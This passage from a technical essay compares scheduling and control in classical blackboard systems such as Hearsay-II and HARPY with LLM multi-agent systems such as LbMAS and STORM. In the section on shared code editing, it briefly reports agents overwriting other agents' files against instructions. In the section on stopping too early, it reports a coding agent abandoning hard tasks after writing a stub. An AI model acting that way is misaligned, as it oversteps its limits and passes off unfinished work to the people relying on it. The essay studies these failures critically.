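This lets a long phrase compete with a short one, but it complicates the guarantee, because a phrase's density can fall as well as rise when it grows. An invented example shows the difficulty. Divide a recording into three equal parts, with a ceiling of 90 in each, and suppose that only two sentences are possible:

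| Sentence | Word ratings | Shortfall in each part | Density of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 89, 74, 89 | 1, 16, 1 | 6 |
| B | 83, 83, 83 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

Sentence A is better, despite its weak middle word. The scheduler begins with A's first and last words, which have a density of 1. But A's first two words together have a density of 8.5, worse than that of any part of B. If the scheduler could extend phrases only one word at a time, it would set A aside, complete B and stop with the second-best sentence.

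Merging solves this problem. HWIM, like Hearsay-II, could join two phrases when a new word closed the gap between them. Once it finds that A's middle word connects the other two, it can queue all three as one sentence with a density of 6, ahead of B. The same reasoning holds for longer sentences, because a sentence's density is the average of its parts' densities, weighted by duration, so strong parts must balance weak ones. As long as phrases can merge across a weak word, some piece of the best sentence stays ahead of every worse sentence in the queue until the best one is complete.

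#### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The ceiling has to hold for the whole run. If a later word could exceed it, a phrase's shortfall could shrink, and a sentence the system had not yet built might overtake the one it had accepted. HWIM's ceiling held because its word-matching component, the Lexical Retriever, never rated a word predicted later in the run higher than the best word the initial scan had found at that point in the recording.

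The guarantee also assumes that the system considers enough of the possible words for the best sentence to enter the search. Erman and colleagues note that a control strategy using shortfall density could guarantee finding the best answer first if word-level processing were complete. Hearsay-II's initial scan missed about a quarter of the spoken words, so it gave little support for that assumption.

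HWIM's components were also harder to replace, because its scheduler contained detailed knowledge of them and they called one another directly. Hearsay-II's developers had rejected this arrangement to keep knowledge sources interchangeable. In HWIM, a new word matcher might have recognised more words and still broken the guarantee, if it sometimes rated a predicted word above the ceiling.

The main drawback of an admissible strategy during a run was the extra search, since it has to work through every alternative that might still beat a sentence before accepting it. Erman and colleagues call this search more conservative and closer to breadth-first, and caution that an admissible strategy may not be worthwhile if it requires too much extra search. A system with a fixed time limit could run out of time before completing any sentence, when a less careful search might have found the correct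 one.

Even when the search finishes, the best-rated answer can be wrong, because an admissible strategy does not correct the ratings. If "Are Reddy cited by" had led to a complete sentence with a rating of 90, an admissible search would reliably have returned that sentence.

HWIM's developers used performance on test data to calibrate the ratings from each knowledge source, then combined them with Bayes' theorem, whereas Hearsay-II combined ratings by ad hoc methods. Calibration can make the top-rated sentence more likely to be correct, but the proof behind shortfall density holds even if the ratings are bad.

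### Why HARPY made fewer mistakes

HARPY, the Carnegie Mellon recogniser with the compiled network, reduced early mistakes by keeping more interpretations open for longer. It did not have to choose between stopping and looking for another sentence, but it did not guarantee the best answer.

Its developers combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for sounds at word boundaries into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Compiling the network took 13 hours of computer time. Each path through it represented the sounds of one legal sentence. HARPY compared these paths with the recording from left to right, one short segment of sound at a time:

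1. It extended every active path to the nodes that could come next.
2. It added to each path's score according to how well the new node matched the current segment.
3. It found the path with the best score so far.
4. It dropped all paths whose scores were worse than the best by more than a fixed margin.

Because the margin was fixed, many paths survived when the sound was ambiguous and their scores were similar, and few survived when one path was far ahead. HARPY typically had to compare only about 3 percent of the nodes with the recording. The search ended with the last segment, when the system could choose the best path that formed a complete sentence.

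HARPY could still lose the correct sentence if its path fell too far behind at any point. The developers chose the margin by trial runs and made it wide enough for a path to survive several badly matching segments. To use invented numbers again, if the margin were 20 points, a correct sentence that began with a mumbled word might fall 15 points behind, survive, and overtake the leader when the later words matched well. With a margin of 10, HARPY would have discarded it.

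In the Feigenbaum run, the wrong phrase "are Reddy" was ahead of the correct phrase "are any" after two words. A system that kept only the leading phrase would then have discarded the beginning of the right answer. Hearsay-II recovered because its scheduler held both phrases back and worked on the end of the recording, but it could not postpone such choices as often as HARPY did.

The error rates of 5 percent for HARPY and 9 percent for Hearsay-II counted semantic errors, meaning sentences that led to the wrong database query. A wrong word didn't count if the query was still correct, so Hearsay-II's semantic error rate was 9 percent even though it got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of sentences in the same test.

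HARPY also had a better model of word boundaries. Erman and colleagues regard this as an accident of the two systems' histories and see no major obstacle to using the same rules in Hearsay-II. HARPY was tested more thoroughly, partly because its design meant each test took less computation and partly because its developers had settled on a structure earlier.

The size of the gap in error rates is uncertain. Erman and colleagues call the results directly comparable because the systems had the same tasks and test data, but the comparison they reproduce lists 184 test sentences from five speakers for HARPY and only 22 from one speaker for Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate amounts to two mistakes, and one fewer would have brought it level with HARPY. The argument for delayed pruning therefore rests more on how the two searches worked than on the difference between 5 and 9 percent.

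Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the targets a group of scientists set for the programme in 1971. A system was to have a semantic error rate below 10 percent with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. HARPY needed 28 million and Hearsay-II 85 million. HWIM needed 500 million and had a semantic error rate of 56 percent.

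That figure is little evidence for or against using an admissible strategy. HWIM answered questions about travel planning, with a different vocabulary and different speakers, and its grammar was much less restrictive. On average, 196 words could come next in a sentence, compared with 33 in the task where Hearsay-II had a 9 percent error rate. Hearsay-II's error rate rose to 26 percent on a task where the average was 46.

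## Switching between lines of work without making progress

A scheduler thrashes when it repeatedly switches between lines of work without advancing any of them. Hearsay-II's scheduler sometimes made the opposite mistake and stayed with a wrong hypothesis too long. Thrashing gets less attention in the older literature than false peaks do. Durfee and Lesser (1986), in *Incremental Planning to Control a Blackboard-Based Problem Solver*, built a planner that reduced wasted steps, but their paper never uses the word "thrashing". Neither does the account of the 1987 workshop by Dodhiawala and colleagues, although the workshop had a panel on control. The closest behaviour that researchers reported by name is distraction.

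### Distraction between copies of Hearsay-II

*A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) describes experiments in which three complete copies of Hearsay-II worked on one sentence. Each copy received part of the recording, and the parts overlapped so that every word was complete in at least one of them. The copies exchanged partial results, such as phrases. Together they reached the same result as a single system, slightly faster, and they still worked when the communication channel was faulty.

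The copies also interfered with one another's work. A copy whose data ruled out few possibilities would quickly produce a wrong phrase and send it out. The copy that received it might then try to extend that phrase instead of its own correct one.

Lesser attributes this switching partly to the system using one rating for both how likely a received phrase was to be right and how important it was to build on it. As a result, a message rated likely to be right also redirected work. A later system rated likelihood and importance separately.

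Timing was another cause. Lesser gives an example in which a single system completes a task rated 90 and then uses the result to revise its other ratings. One remaining task falls from 50 to 40, and another rises from 40 to 60. When two agents divide the same work, the agent responsible for those two tasks has to choose between them before the result arrives, so it wrongly picks the one rated 50.

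Distraction is a single move from a good line of work to a bad one, while thrashing requires repeated moves. Lesser describes distraction in the Hearsay-II experiments but doesn't give a rate or describe agents going back and forth. The claim that classical blackboard systems thrashed is therefore mostly inferred from how their schedulers worked.

### How a scheduler can keep switching

Durfee and Lesser point out that a purely data-directed system can evaluate an action only by how desirable its expected immediate result is, not by whether it would help settle a larger question.

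Suppose a system is tracking a vehicle by its sound and has two rival partial tracks, A and B. It can try to extend either one by testing candidate positions for the next moment. A's best candidate has a priority of 80, and each later one is 5 points lower than the one before. B's candidates start at 78 and fall in the same way. Analysing a faint signal from a place that both tracks must pass through has a priority of 62. These numbers are invented. Suppose every candidate, when tested, proves to need an impossibly sharp turn.

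| Step | Best for A | Best for B | Action run | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 78 | Extend A | Fails |
| 2 | 75 | 78 | Extend B | Fails |
| 3 | 75 | 73 | Extend A | Fails |
| 4 | 70 | 73 | Extend B | Fails |

After four steps, the scheduler has extended neither track, although it has followed its ratings correctly each time. It will keep alternating until step 9, when the best remaining candidates have priorities of 60 and 58. It will analyse the faint signal only then, though doing so at the start might have shown where the vehicle was heading.

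The switching itself does little harm here, because both tracks stay on the board and the system can resume either one. If the candidates had fitted, the same alternation would have built two tracks side by side, as a breadth-first search does. The system wastes effort by repeating a kind of step that keeps failing, leaving more useful evidence unused.

A single rating also doesn't record why an attempt failed. Carver and Lesser (1993) note in *A Planner for the Control of Problem-Solving Systems* that a system that has only final ratings can do little after a failure except try the next-highest-rated alternative. That alternative may have earned its rating from the same factors as the one that failed. In the example, the scheduler cannot record that sharp turns are the problem with both tracks. An LLM control unit, such as the one in LbMAS, could at least read why an attempt failed if an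 agent had written the reason on the board.

### Durfee and Lesser's planner

Durfee and Lesser worked with the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulation in which blackboard systems tracked vehicles from acoustic data. Some of the data were noise, which could be louder than the vehicle. Their planner first built a rough overview of the possible solutions, then used it to decide what to work on.

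The planner built the overview by grouping hypotheses about the same data, then groups that were close together in space, and finally groups that a vehicle could have passed through in succession. In one illustration, this reduced the board to four candidate routes. The overview ignored many of the constraints that the knowledge sources applied, so it took much less work to produce than a solution, but three of the four routes were impossible. It was still useful because all four routes passed through the same two regions at the third and fourth moments, so work on those regions would help whichever route was right.

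The planner ordered its intermediate goals by three rules of thumb:

- **Shared goals first.** If several possible solutions need the same result, get that result before choosing among them.
- **Cheap goals first.** A cheap result gives early guidance, and if it is poor, the planner can drop the plan without having spent much.
- **Discriminating goals first.** When the possible solutions have nothing more in common, work where they differ most.

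The third rule supplies something that Hearsay-II's five scheduling principles lacked, a direct reward for telling rivals apart.

The planner worked out detailed steps only for the next goal, because the result might change everything after it. After each step, it compared the result with its prediction. If they disagreed, it tried to repair the plan, and if that failed, it switched to the next-best plan. Because it switched only after a failed prediction, a small change in ratings was no longer enough to cause a switch.

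#### What the planner saved

Durfee and Lesser compared runs with and without the planner in several simulated situations. They counted how many times the system ran a knowledge source and measured total computing time, since planning takes time too.

In one situation, the strongest signals were noise and the weakest came from the regions shared by all the possible routes. Without the planner, the system started with the noise and tried to connect it through the shared regions. The turns this required were too sharp, and the system only later worked its way back out to the correct data. With the planner, it needed far fewer steps because it started in the shared regions and found a short track there that led it to the correct data on either side.

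The first rule can slow the system down. In one variant, Durfee and Lesser filled the shared regions with many competing hypotheses, so that working there took much more effort. A planner that still began with those regions needed more steps than the system needed without a planner. When the planner also estimated the effort required, it started elsewhere and used those results to limit the work in the crowded regions, and the number of steps fell again.

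The case closest to thrashing had two vehicles moving side by side, with every data point equally well sensed, so the scheduler had almost no basis in the ratings for choosing what to do next. Without the planner, the system developed all the points in parallel, joined pairs of them in every possible way, and then combined the pairs into longer tracks, which took 85 knowledge source runs. With the planner, it focused on building longer tracks sooner and detected failed extensions more quickly, and it needed 44 runs. The planner had to consider 32 possible solutions, which added significant overhead.

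Durfee and Lesser's experiments show that a scheduler that looks only one step ahead can waste about half its steps in an unfavourable case. This is an example of effort spread too thinly, and they do not report how often the system switched between lines of work. They tested a handful of constructed situations, which give little evidence of how often such cases arise.

Another run shows that work on an abandoned line need not be wasted. Two vehicles were again moving in parallel, but this time there was loud noise between them. The planner's first two plans failed because of sharp turns. One of the abandoned plans had already built a piece of track that a later plan needed, so the planner added a step to use it.

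#### Control plans in BB1

BB1, a blackboard system developed at Stanford, kept its plans for how to proceed on a separate, layered control blackboard, so it could reason about its strategy in the same way as it reasoned about the problem. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987) describe how BB1 combined hierarchical planning and goal-directed reasoning with opportunistic focusing, which means shifting quickly to whatever looks promising. They demonstrated this in PROTEAN, a program for working out protein structures. At the 1987 workshop, Alan Garvey presented experiments in which control reasoning in PROTEAN saved more work than it added. Dodhiawala and colleagues call the results conclusive but give no figures, and an overall saving would not show whether BB1 switched between lines of work less often or chose better ones.

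### Repetition, drift and conflicting edits among LLM agents

There is more data on LLM agents, although most of it concerns related behaviour. Cemri and Pan (2025) examined 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent LLM frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without progress, made up 15.7 percent. Task derailment, in which the work moves away from the assigned task, made up 7.4 percent. Two changes to system design that they tested improved success by 9.4 and 15.6 percent, but many failures remained.

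An agent that runs the same search five times is repeating a step, but it has only one line of work, so the 15.7 percent is not a rate of thrashing. Repetition also doesn't necessarily explain why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure categories to other agents and found step repetition in 71 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. A monitor that stopped every agent that repeated a step would have stopped most of those successful runs. Some repetition may be an ordinary part of exploring a problem.

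#### Debates that get worse

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied drift in multi-agent debate. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert persona, discussed a task for seven turns and voted on a solution after each one. Becker and colleagues scored every solution against the correct answer, with M(r) as the score after turn r. The change in a single turn is

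F(r) = M(r) − M(r − 1)

A debate has problem drift if these changes add up to less than zero over a stretch of turns. It has recovered if the total later returns to zero or above.

The agents first agreed within two turns in 99 percent of cases, so the remaining turns mostly tested what agents do when they already have an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, most answers did not change in quality after the first turn. Of 1,119 debates, 97 ended with a worse answer and 45 with a better one, a net loss of 4.65 percentage points.

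Drift was much more common in writing tasks, where 89 percent of debates about paraphrases drifted at some point. This figure overstates the damage, because those tasks were scored on similarity to a reference text, so a small change of wording could lower the score.

The totals can't show directly whether agents went back and forth, because an answer that goes from right to wrong and back to right adds up to zero and counts as a recovery. The number of declines gives some indication. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, 6.6 percent of debates drifted and the average over all debates was 0.07 declining turns, or about one decline per drifting debate. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, there were about 1.2 declines per drifting debate. Groups seldom moved repeatedly between right and wrong answers on these tasks, though they may have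 moved between different wrong ones. For paraphrases the figure was about 2.5, which fits a pattern of repeated small edits.

Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked a lack of progress in 60, a category that included repetition, circular discussion and unproductive disagreement. Becker and colleagues point out that going in circles cannot by itself lower a score, because the score falls only if the answer changes. They attribute the drop to agents that have converged and run out of things to say, and so begin to propose small changes, some of which make the answer worse. On a shared board, the same habit would gradually worsen a good draft after the useful work was over.

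The setup probably encouraged circular discussion. Agents could see only the previous turn and the solution the group had last voted for, so they could not tell when they had already rejected an idea. A blackboard that keeps failed attempts would remove this cause if the agents read it.

#### Agents editing the same files

The clearest mechanism for a loop between LLM agents is shared editing of code. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that lets several agents edit one codebase. STORM gives each file a version number. If any file an agent has read changes before the agent submits an edit, STORM rejects the edit and returns the current version.

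This prevents an agent from silently overwriting another agent's work, but two agents can now block each other. Suppose one has read file Y and is editing X, while the other has read X and is editing Y. Each successful edit makes the other agent's work out of date, and that agent has to start again. To prevent these "repeated alternating conflicts", Liu and colleagues give an agent whose edit has been rejected a short reservation on the file it was trying to change. They do not say how often such conflicts occurred without the reservation.

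On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 code repositories to complete, STORM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5 percent of the tests in each repository. A system that gave every agent a separate copy and merged the results passed 63.8 percent. A system that only instructed agents to keep to their own part of the shared code passed 65.4 percent, and Liu and colleagues report that agents often broke that instruction and overwrote files. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the reservation. STORM also scored higher than a single Sonnet agent, which passed 66.4 percent, but with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro the single agent had the better average.

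### Why preventing one failure can cause the other

Making switching harder can reduce thrashing, but it can also delay useful switches. Suppose the scheduler in the tracking example may leave its current line only when an alternative is at least 10 points better than the next step on that line. It now tries three extensions of A, then five of B, then three more of A before it analyses the faint signal. The number of switches falls from eight to three, counting the final switch to the signal. But the scheduler reaches the signal, which is the evidence it needs, at step 12 instead of step 9, because the rule makes it as hard to leave a line that should be abandoned as one that is worth continuing.

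Making it easier to switch lines of work has the opposite risk. If a remedy for stagnation at a false peak, like Hearsay-II's, waited only a short time before acting, it would interrupt a correct line that needed several steps before it showed any improvement. If it then interrupted the next line in the same way, the system would start thrashing.

Lesser describes the same conflict between agents. The more weight an agent gives to what others send, the more easily they distract it. An agent that favours its own results is harder to distract, but it makes less use of information that could correct it. A fixed balance worked when one agent was known to have better data, for example because another's sensors were unreliable, but often nobody could tell this in advance.

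Durfee and Lesser's planner partly avoids the choice, because a step that both rivals need is useful without committing to either, and a step that discriminates between them gives a reason to commit. In the tracking example, it would analyse the faint signal first. The crowded regions in their experiment show the limit of this approach, since a shared step can take more work than trying one of the rivals. Carver and Lesser tried to combine commitment with flexibility in a later planner. It kept its goals and the reasons for them, but a "refocusing" mechanism let it postpone or reopen a choice as new information came in. They report significant performance improvements despite the overhead of planning.

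LLM agents sometimes continue working too long and sometimes stop too early. Cemri and Pan attribute 12.4 percent of failures to agents that did not recognise when to end their work and 6.2 percent to agents that ended it too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and labelled 33.2 percent of them "anchor-driven recovery failure", which suggests that groups kept an earlier answer when they should have corrected it. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) report that a coding agent working alone abandoned up to half of hard tasks after writing a stub in a single file. Pairs of agents that could claim files and announce what they were doing abandoned fewer, at least with models that ran reliably in the test software.

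In practice, it is hard to tell which failure is under way. Becker and colleagues had a language model compare successive solutions and flag drift as it happened. On MMLU-Pro it detected 57 percent of the cases, but only 15 percent of its alarms were correct, so it mostly interrupted debates that were not drifting. Redoing the flagged turns still reduced the average loss from 4.65 to 2.59 percentage points. Ending every debate after one turn would have avoided the loss entirely, but it would also have given up the improvements that longer discussion brought in 4 to 38 percent of debates, depending on the task.

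## What LLM blackboard systems kept from the older design and what they dropped

LbMAS, Han and Zhang's system, keeps the basic parts of a classical blackboard system. But it has no credibility ratings, and it usually stops when one of its agents judges that the board has enough information to answer the question. Some later systems restore part of the missing control.

### How LbMAS answers a question

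Han and Zhang built LbMAS on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each new agent gets one of the two at random. Much stronger models are now available, so the results are better evidence about the design than about what a blackboard system could achieve today.

A run has five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and names one to three kinds of expert who could help. The system creates an agent for each. It also has five agents with fixed roles: planner, critic, conflict-resolver, cleaner and decider.
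2. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of each agent, and picks the agents that will act in this round.
3. The chosen agents act one after another. Each reads the board and adds a message, so an agent late in the round has already read what the earlier ones wrote.
4. The control unit chooses again. The rounds continue until the decider gives a final answer or the system has completed four of them.
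5. Every agent then answers the question from what is on the board, and the system picks the answer most similar to the others.

The planner breaks a hard question into smaller tasks. The critic lists messages it considers wrong or misleading, and the agents that wrote them have to reconsider. The conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other. Those agents discuss the conflict, if necessary in a private part of the board, and each writes a new message. The cleaner picks out messages it considers useless or redundant, and the system deletes them. The decider either gives a final answer or writes that it is waiting for more information.

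In the final vote, each answer a gets a score:

V(a) = the sum of sim(a, b) over all the other answers b

sim(a, b) measures how similar two answers are. Suppose it is 1 when both answers are the same multiple-choice option and 0 otherwise. If six agents answer A, A, A, A, B and C, each A scores 3, B and C score 0, and the system returns A. On multiple-choice questions, the rule is therefore a plurality vote. It measures how much the agents agree and ignores their evidence.

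Han and Zhang tried taking the final answer from the decider and from a vote, and the two methods were almost equally accurate. They conclude that the decider and the other agents had usually reached a consensus. But the vote is a weak check on the decider, because the voters have probably read the decider's answer before giving their own. In the published algorithm, every message goes on the board as soon as an agent writes it.

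### LbMAS and Hearsay-II part by part

| Part | Hearsay-II | LbMAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributors | Thirteen programs with different knowledge | Six to eight agents, each running one of two models |
| Choice of next step | A numerical priority for every waiting contribution | A model picks agents from their descriptions |
| Credibility | A rating for every hypothesis | None |
| Old entries | Stay on the board, though STOP can deactivate them | The cleaner can delete them |
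| Unfinished rivals | STOP estimates the best rating each could reach | No estimate |
| End of the run | No rival worth extending, or no resources left | The decider's judgement, or four rounds |
| Final answer | The highest-rated sentence | The decider's answer, or the one most similar to the rest |

Like the knowledge sources in Hearsay-II, the agents in LbMAS communicate only through the board. They depend on it even more, because Han and Zhang removed the separate memory that LLM agents normally have.

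A deletion is hard to undo because even the agent that wrote the message has no record of it. If the cleaner removes the only message that contains the right answer, the group may not recover it. Hearsay-II, by contrast, could bring back word sequences it had discarded for their low ratings. Deleting a dissenting message also makes the remaining messages look more unanimous to the next agent. Han and Zhang don't report how often the cleaner removed something correct.

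LbMAS has no ratings, so it cannot have a false peak in the strict sense. A wrong answer repeated in several messages could still attract further work, because the control unit and the agents all read those messages. LbMAS could not use Hearsay-II's remedy for stagnation, because it has no measure of progress to check.

The decider is instructed to judge only whether the messages are enough to get the final answer. STOP estimated how good a rival might become before dropping it, but the decider isn't told to do this or to consider which alternatives remain. It can therefore end the run in the same round that the first plausible answer appears.

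LbMAS also relies on agents that can persuade one another. When a Hearsay-II knowledge source compared the word "any" with the recording, the result did not depend on how many other programs favoured "Reddy". An LbMAS expert reads the others' conclusions and may adopt them, which is the behaviour that conformity experiments measure. Han and Zhang tell experts in the prompt that they need not fully agree with what is on the board, but did not test whether this helps.

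### Accuracy and agreement

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions. It averaged 81.68 percent accuracy, the highest among the systems in their main comparison. They report an average improvement of 4.33 percentage points over single models that reason step by step, but that baseline is the mean of Llama and Qwen. Qwen alone averaged 80.09 percent, so LbMAS beat the better model by 1.59 points.

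On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen alone scored 76.4 percent and LbMAS scored 72.8 percent. A version of LbMAS that used only Qwen reached 78.6 percent, so mixing in the weaker model seems to have lowered the score. Hearsay-II's scheduler factored in each knowledge source's reliability, but LbMAS assigns its models at random, so the weaker one can end up as the decider. The mixture did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 54.04 percent against 50.50 percent for the Llama-only version and 47.47 percent for the Qwen-only version.

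For three of the tests, Han and Zhang also report how often all the agents agreed. They do not report the last column below, which follows from the other figures if the agreement rates and vote accuracies come from the same runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Questions | All agents agreed | Vote correct | All agreed on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
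| MMLU | 1,140 | 89.8% | 85.17% | 4.6 to 14.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 52.5% | 54.04% | 0 to 46.0% |
| MATH | 500 | 29.4% | 72.60% | 0 to 27.4% |

When all the agents agree, the vote returns their shared answer. On MMLU they agreed on about 1,024 questions, but the vote was right on only 971 across the whole test. The agents must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for at least about 53 questions, or 4.6 percent of the test. The vote was wrong on 169 questions in total, so the share could be as high as 14.8 percent.

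On GPQA, the agents agreed unanimously on about 104 questions, and the vote was right on 107 and wrong on 91. The share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every unanimous answer was correct, to 46 percent, if the agents were unanimous on all 91 questions where the vote was wrong.

Judging a stopping rule based on agreement requires knowing how accurate the answers were when all the agents agreed. Han and Zhang do not report this figure. From their numbers, it could be anywhere from 83 to 95 percent on MMLU and from 12.5 to 100 percent on GPQA. The GPQA range is so wide that the results give almost no evidence about whether agreement on hard science questions was a good reason to stop.

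The figures also don't show how the agents came to agree. Qwen alone answered 84.82 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, so many agents may have known the answer without reading the board, and two similar models may make the same mistakes. To identify conformity, Han and Zhang would have had to record each agent's answer before it read anyone else's. The true agreement rate on MATH may be higher than 29.4 percent, because the answers are numbers, words or expressions and two agents can write the same one differently.

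### Rounds, deletions and sampling error

Han and Zhang also varied the maximum number of rounds. Each cell gives the vote's accuracy, followed in brackets by the average number of rounds the system used.

| Limit | MMLU (1,140) | GPQA-Diamond (198) | MATH (500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 rounds | 84.28% (2.00) | 52.02% (2.00) | 72.80% (2.00) |
| 4 rounds | 85.17% (2.88) | 54.04% (3.29) | 72.60% (3.04) |
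| 6 rounds | 84.21% (3.06) | 53.03% (3.44) | 71.60% (3.34) |
| 8 rounds | 84.21% (3.15) | 51.01% (3.46) | 74.80% (3.35) |

Four rounds gave the best result on MMLU and GPQA, and eight rounds on MATH. But with samples of this size, the 95 percent margin of error on a single score is about 2 percentage points for MMLU, 7 for GPQA and 4 for MATH. The largest differences between round limits are smaller, at 1.0 point for MMLU, 3.0 for GPQA (six questions) and 3.2 for MATH. Since every version answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller effects, but Han and Zhang don't provide one.

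The paper's average round counts under the four-round limit are also inconsistent. The system averaged 3.05 rounds on GPQA and 3.29 on MATH according to the text, but 3.29 and 3.04 according to the table. One of them may have the two tests swapped. Either way, both tests took more rounds than MMLU, which supports the paper's claim that harder questions take longer.

The averages also show that the decider usually ended a run, so in practice LbMAS stops when one model judges that it should. Raising the limit from four rounds to eight added an average of only 0.27 rounds on MMLU, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.31 on MATH. Each run that continued past the fourth round would have added at least one, so if the runs were otherwise alike, at most 27, 17 and 31 percent of them did so, and the decider ended the rest. The decider almost never stopped a run in the first round, since the average under a two-round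 limit was 2.00 on all three tests. Han and Zhang's example of an easy question that ended after one round must therefore be unusual.

Han and Zhang tested the cleaner by having it mark redundant messages instead of deleting them. Accuracy fell from 85.17 to 84.38 percent on MMLU, from 54.04 to 53.53 on GPQA and from 72.60 to 71.00 on MATH. They conclude that managing the board's content is necessary. But the drops amount to nine questions out of 1,140, one out of 198 and eight out of 500, all within sampling error and too small to show that deletion helps. The results also don't rule out that deletion sometimes removes a correct minority answer.

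Removing the control unit had a much larger effect. The agents then decided for themselves whether to respond, and the system used 3.7 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on MMLU, 4.5 times as many on GPQA and 2.9 times as many on MATH. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

In Hearsay-II, by contrast, choosing contributions by priority also reduced errors. A likely reason is that Hearsay-II had far more tasks waiting than it could run. LbMAS has at most eight agents, so nearly all of them can contribute within a few rounds, whichever it picks first.

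### Adding ratings and keeping rivals

Later work offers some evidence that unrated entries can do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents*, had small models answer questions about images, either directly or after writing notes on a board. On 800 questions about charts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 13.9 percent exactly right without a board and 8.1 percent with one. With two agents, one collecting evidence and one checking it, the figure was 12.0 percent.

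In a typical failure, the model misread a chart, wrote down the wrong value, and later treated that note as evidence instead of looking at the chart again. The agent was working alone, so a board can reinforce an error without social pressure. When Zhou had the model check each note against the image and discard unsupported ones, most of the lost accuracy returned. On questions about slides, the board did not hurt the single agent, which scored 68.0 percent without it and 68.5 percent with it. Zhou warns against applying the results to the strongest models.

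Some systems give each entry a number or a status and keep weak hypotheses available instead of immediately accepting or deleting them. *Hound* (2025), a system for security audits, records suspected flaws as hypotheses, each with its evidence and a confidence value. It rejects a hypothesis whose confidence falls to 0.1 or below, and at the end another model reads the relevant source files and gives a verdict. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from documents and holds doubtful ones on the board until other agents vote on them.

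A confidence value is useful only if something ties it to the evidence. The sample blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) resolves conflicts in favour of the entry with the higher confidence, and the default confidence is 1.0. An agent that doesn't rate its entry would therefore override one that honestly reports 0.8. In Hearsay-II, a separate program called RPOL assigned the ratings and based them on the recording.

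Other proposals rate the candidate answers instead of the individual messages. *DarkForest* (2026) groups the agents' answers, calculates each group's share of the total support, and records the leader's margin over the runner-up. LbMAS computes no such margin, so it does not distinguish a narrow win from a wide one. The margin does not measure how good an undeveloped alternative could become, however. *Position* (2026) argues for a controller that assigns a probability to each hypothesis and treats every agent's message as noisy evidence, weighted by that agent's reliability. The controller uses these probabilities to decide which agent to ask next and when to stop. An agent that changed its mind and joined the majority would then add one more piece of evidence without settling the question.

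#### A search that returns to neglected drafts

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, examined how far modern agent systems have adopted mechanisms from ten older architectures. For every architecture except Hearsay-II, they found at least one modern system that reproduced the control mechanism. The two general frameworks they matched with Hearsay-II, AutoGen and AgentScope, share messages and state but have no common way to value partial solutions and no scheduler that uses such values to choose work. They call their ratings provisional, and a single person assigned them. None of their searches specifically targeted blackboard systems, and they appear to have missed at least one counterexample.

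That counterexample is a system for programming contests, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, published two months before Fan and Lan closed their search. Its board holds several rival strategies for a problem, each with a priority that changes as test results come in. It also holds failed test cases, which agents can reuse when they work on another strategy. The system scores every draft program mainly by its test results, and a search procedure uses the scores to choose which draft to develop next:

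priority = average score + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

- The average score covers the draft and the versions developed from it.
- n is the number of times the search has visited this draft.
- N is the number of times it has visited the draft's parent, the version from which this draft and its direct rivals came.
- C sets how strongly the search favours neglected drafts.

Suppose draft A has an average score of 0.6 after 16 visits, and draft B has 0.5 after four. With N = 20 and C = 1, A's priority is 1.04 and B's is 1.37, so the search will probably turn to B, although A has the better results so far. (These numbers are invented, and the system picks at random with a preference for higher priorities.)

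The second term serves a similar purpose to Hearsay-II's stagnation remedy, but it takes effect before progress stops. B's bonus grows every time the search visits A, even while A's score is still improving. Hearsay-II had no such protection against a false peak whose score kept rising.

Wei and colleagues compared this search with three others, using the same agents and board. One was a greedy search, which always took the step that looked best at the time and never went back. On 165 problems from the CodeContests set, the full search solved 77 (46.67 percent) and the greedy search 60 (36.36 percent). The greedy search also came last on the other three sets. These results are more direct evidence than the Hearsay-II experiments that committing early to the leading candidate loses correct answers. However, they come from a task in which running a program gives fairly objective scores, and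 a board of written arguments may have no comparable measure.

### Controlling who can change the board

Several designs avoid LbMAS's problem with deletion by keeping a permanent record. In the system described in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), agents can only add messages. Each message cites the earlier messages or documents it relies on, so a reader can trace a claim to its source. *AISAC* (2025) lets agents edit a shared workspace but records the author and time of every change. It also keeps a separate log of the run that agents can only add to.

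*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks every change before it takes effect. At the start of a task, a model called the Architect defines the layout of the board, what each agent may read and write, and which changes trigger which agent. After that, an ordinary program runs the system. An agent proposes an edit to a specific field, and the program tests it on a temporary copy of the board. If the edit has the wrong format, breaks a rule or touches a field that belongs to another agent, the program rejects it and logs the reason. Agents cannot delete anything unless the Architect has given them that right.

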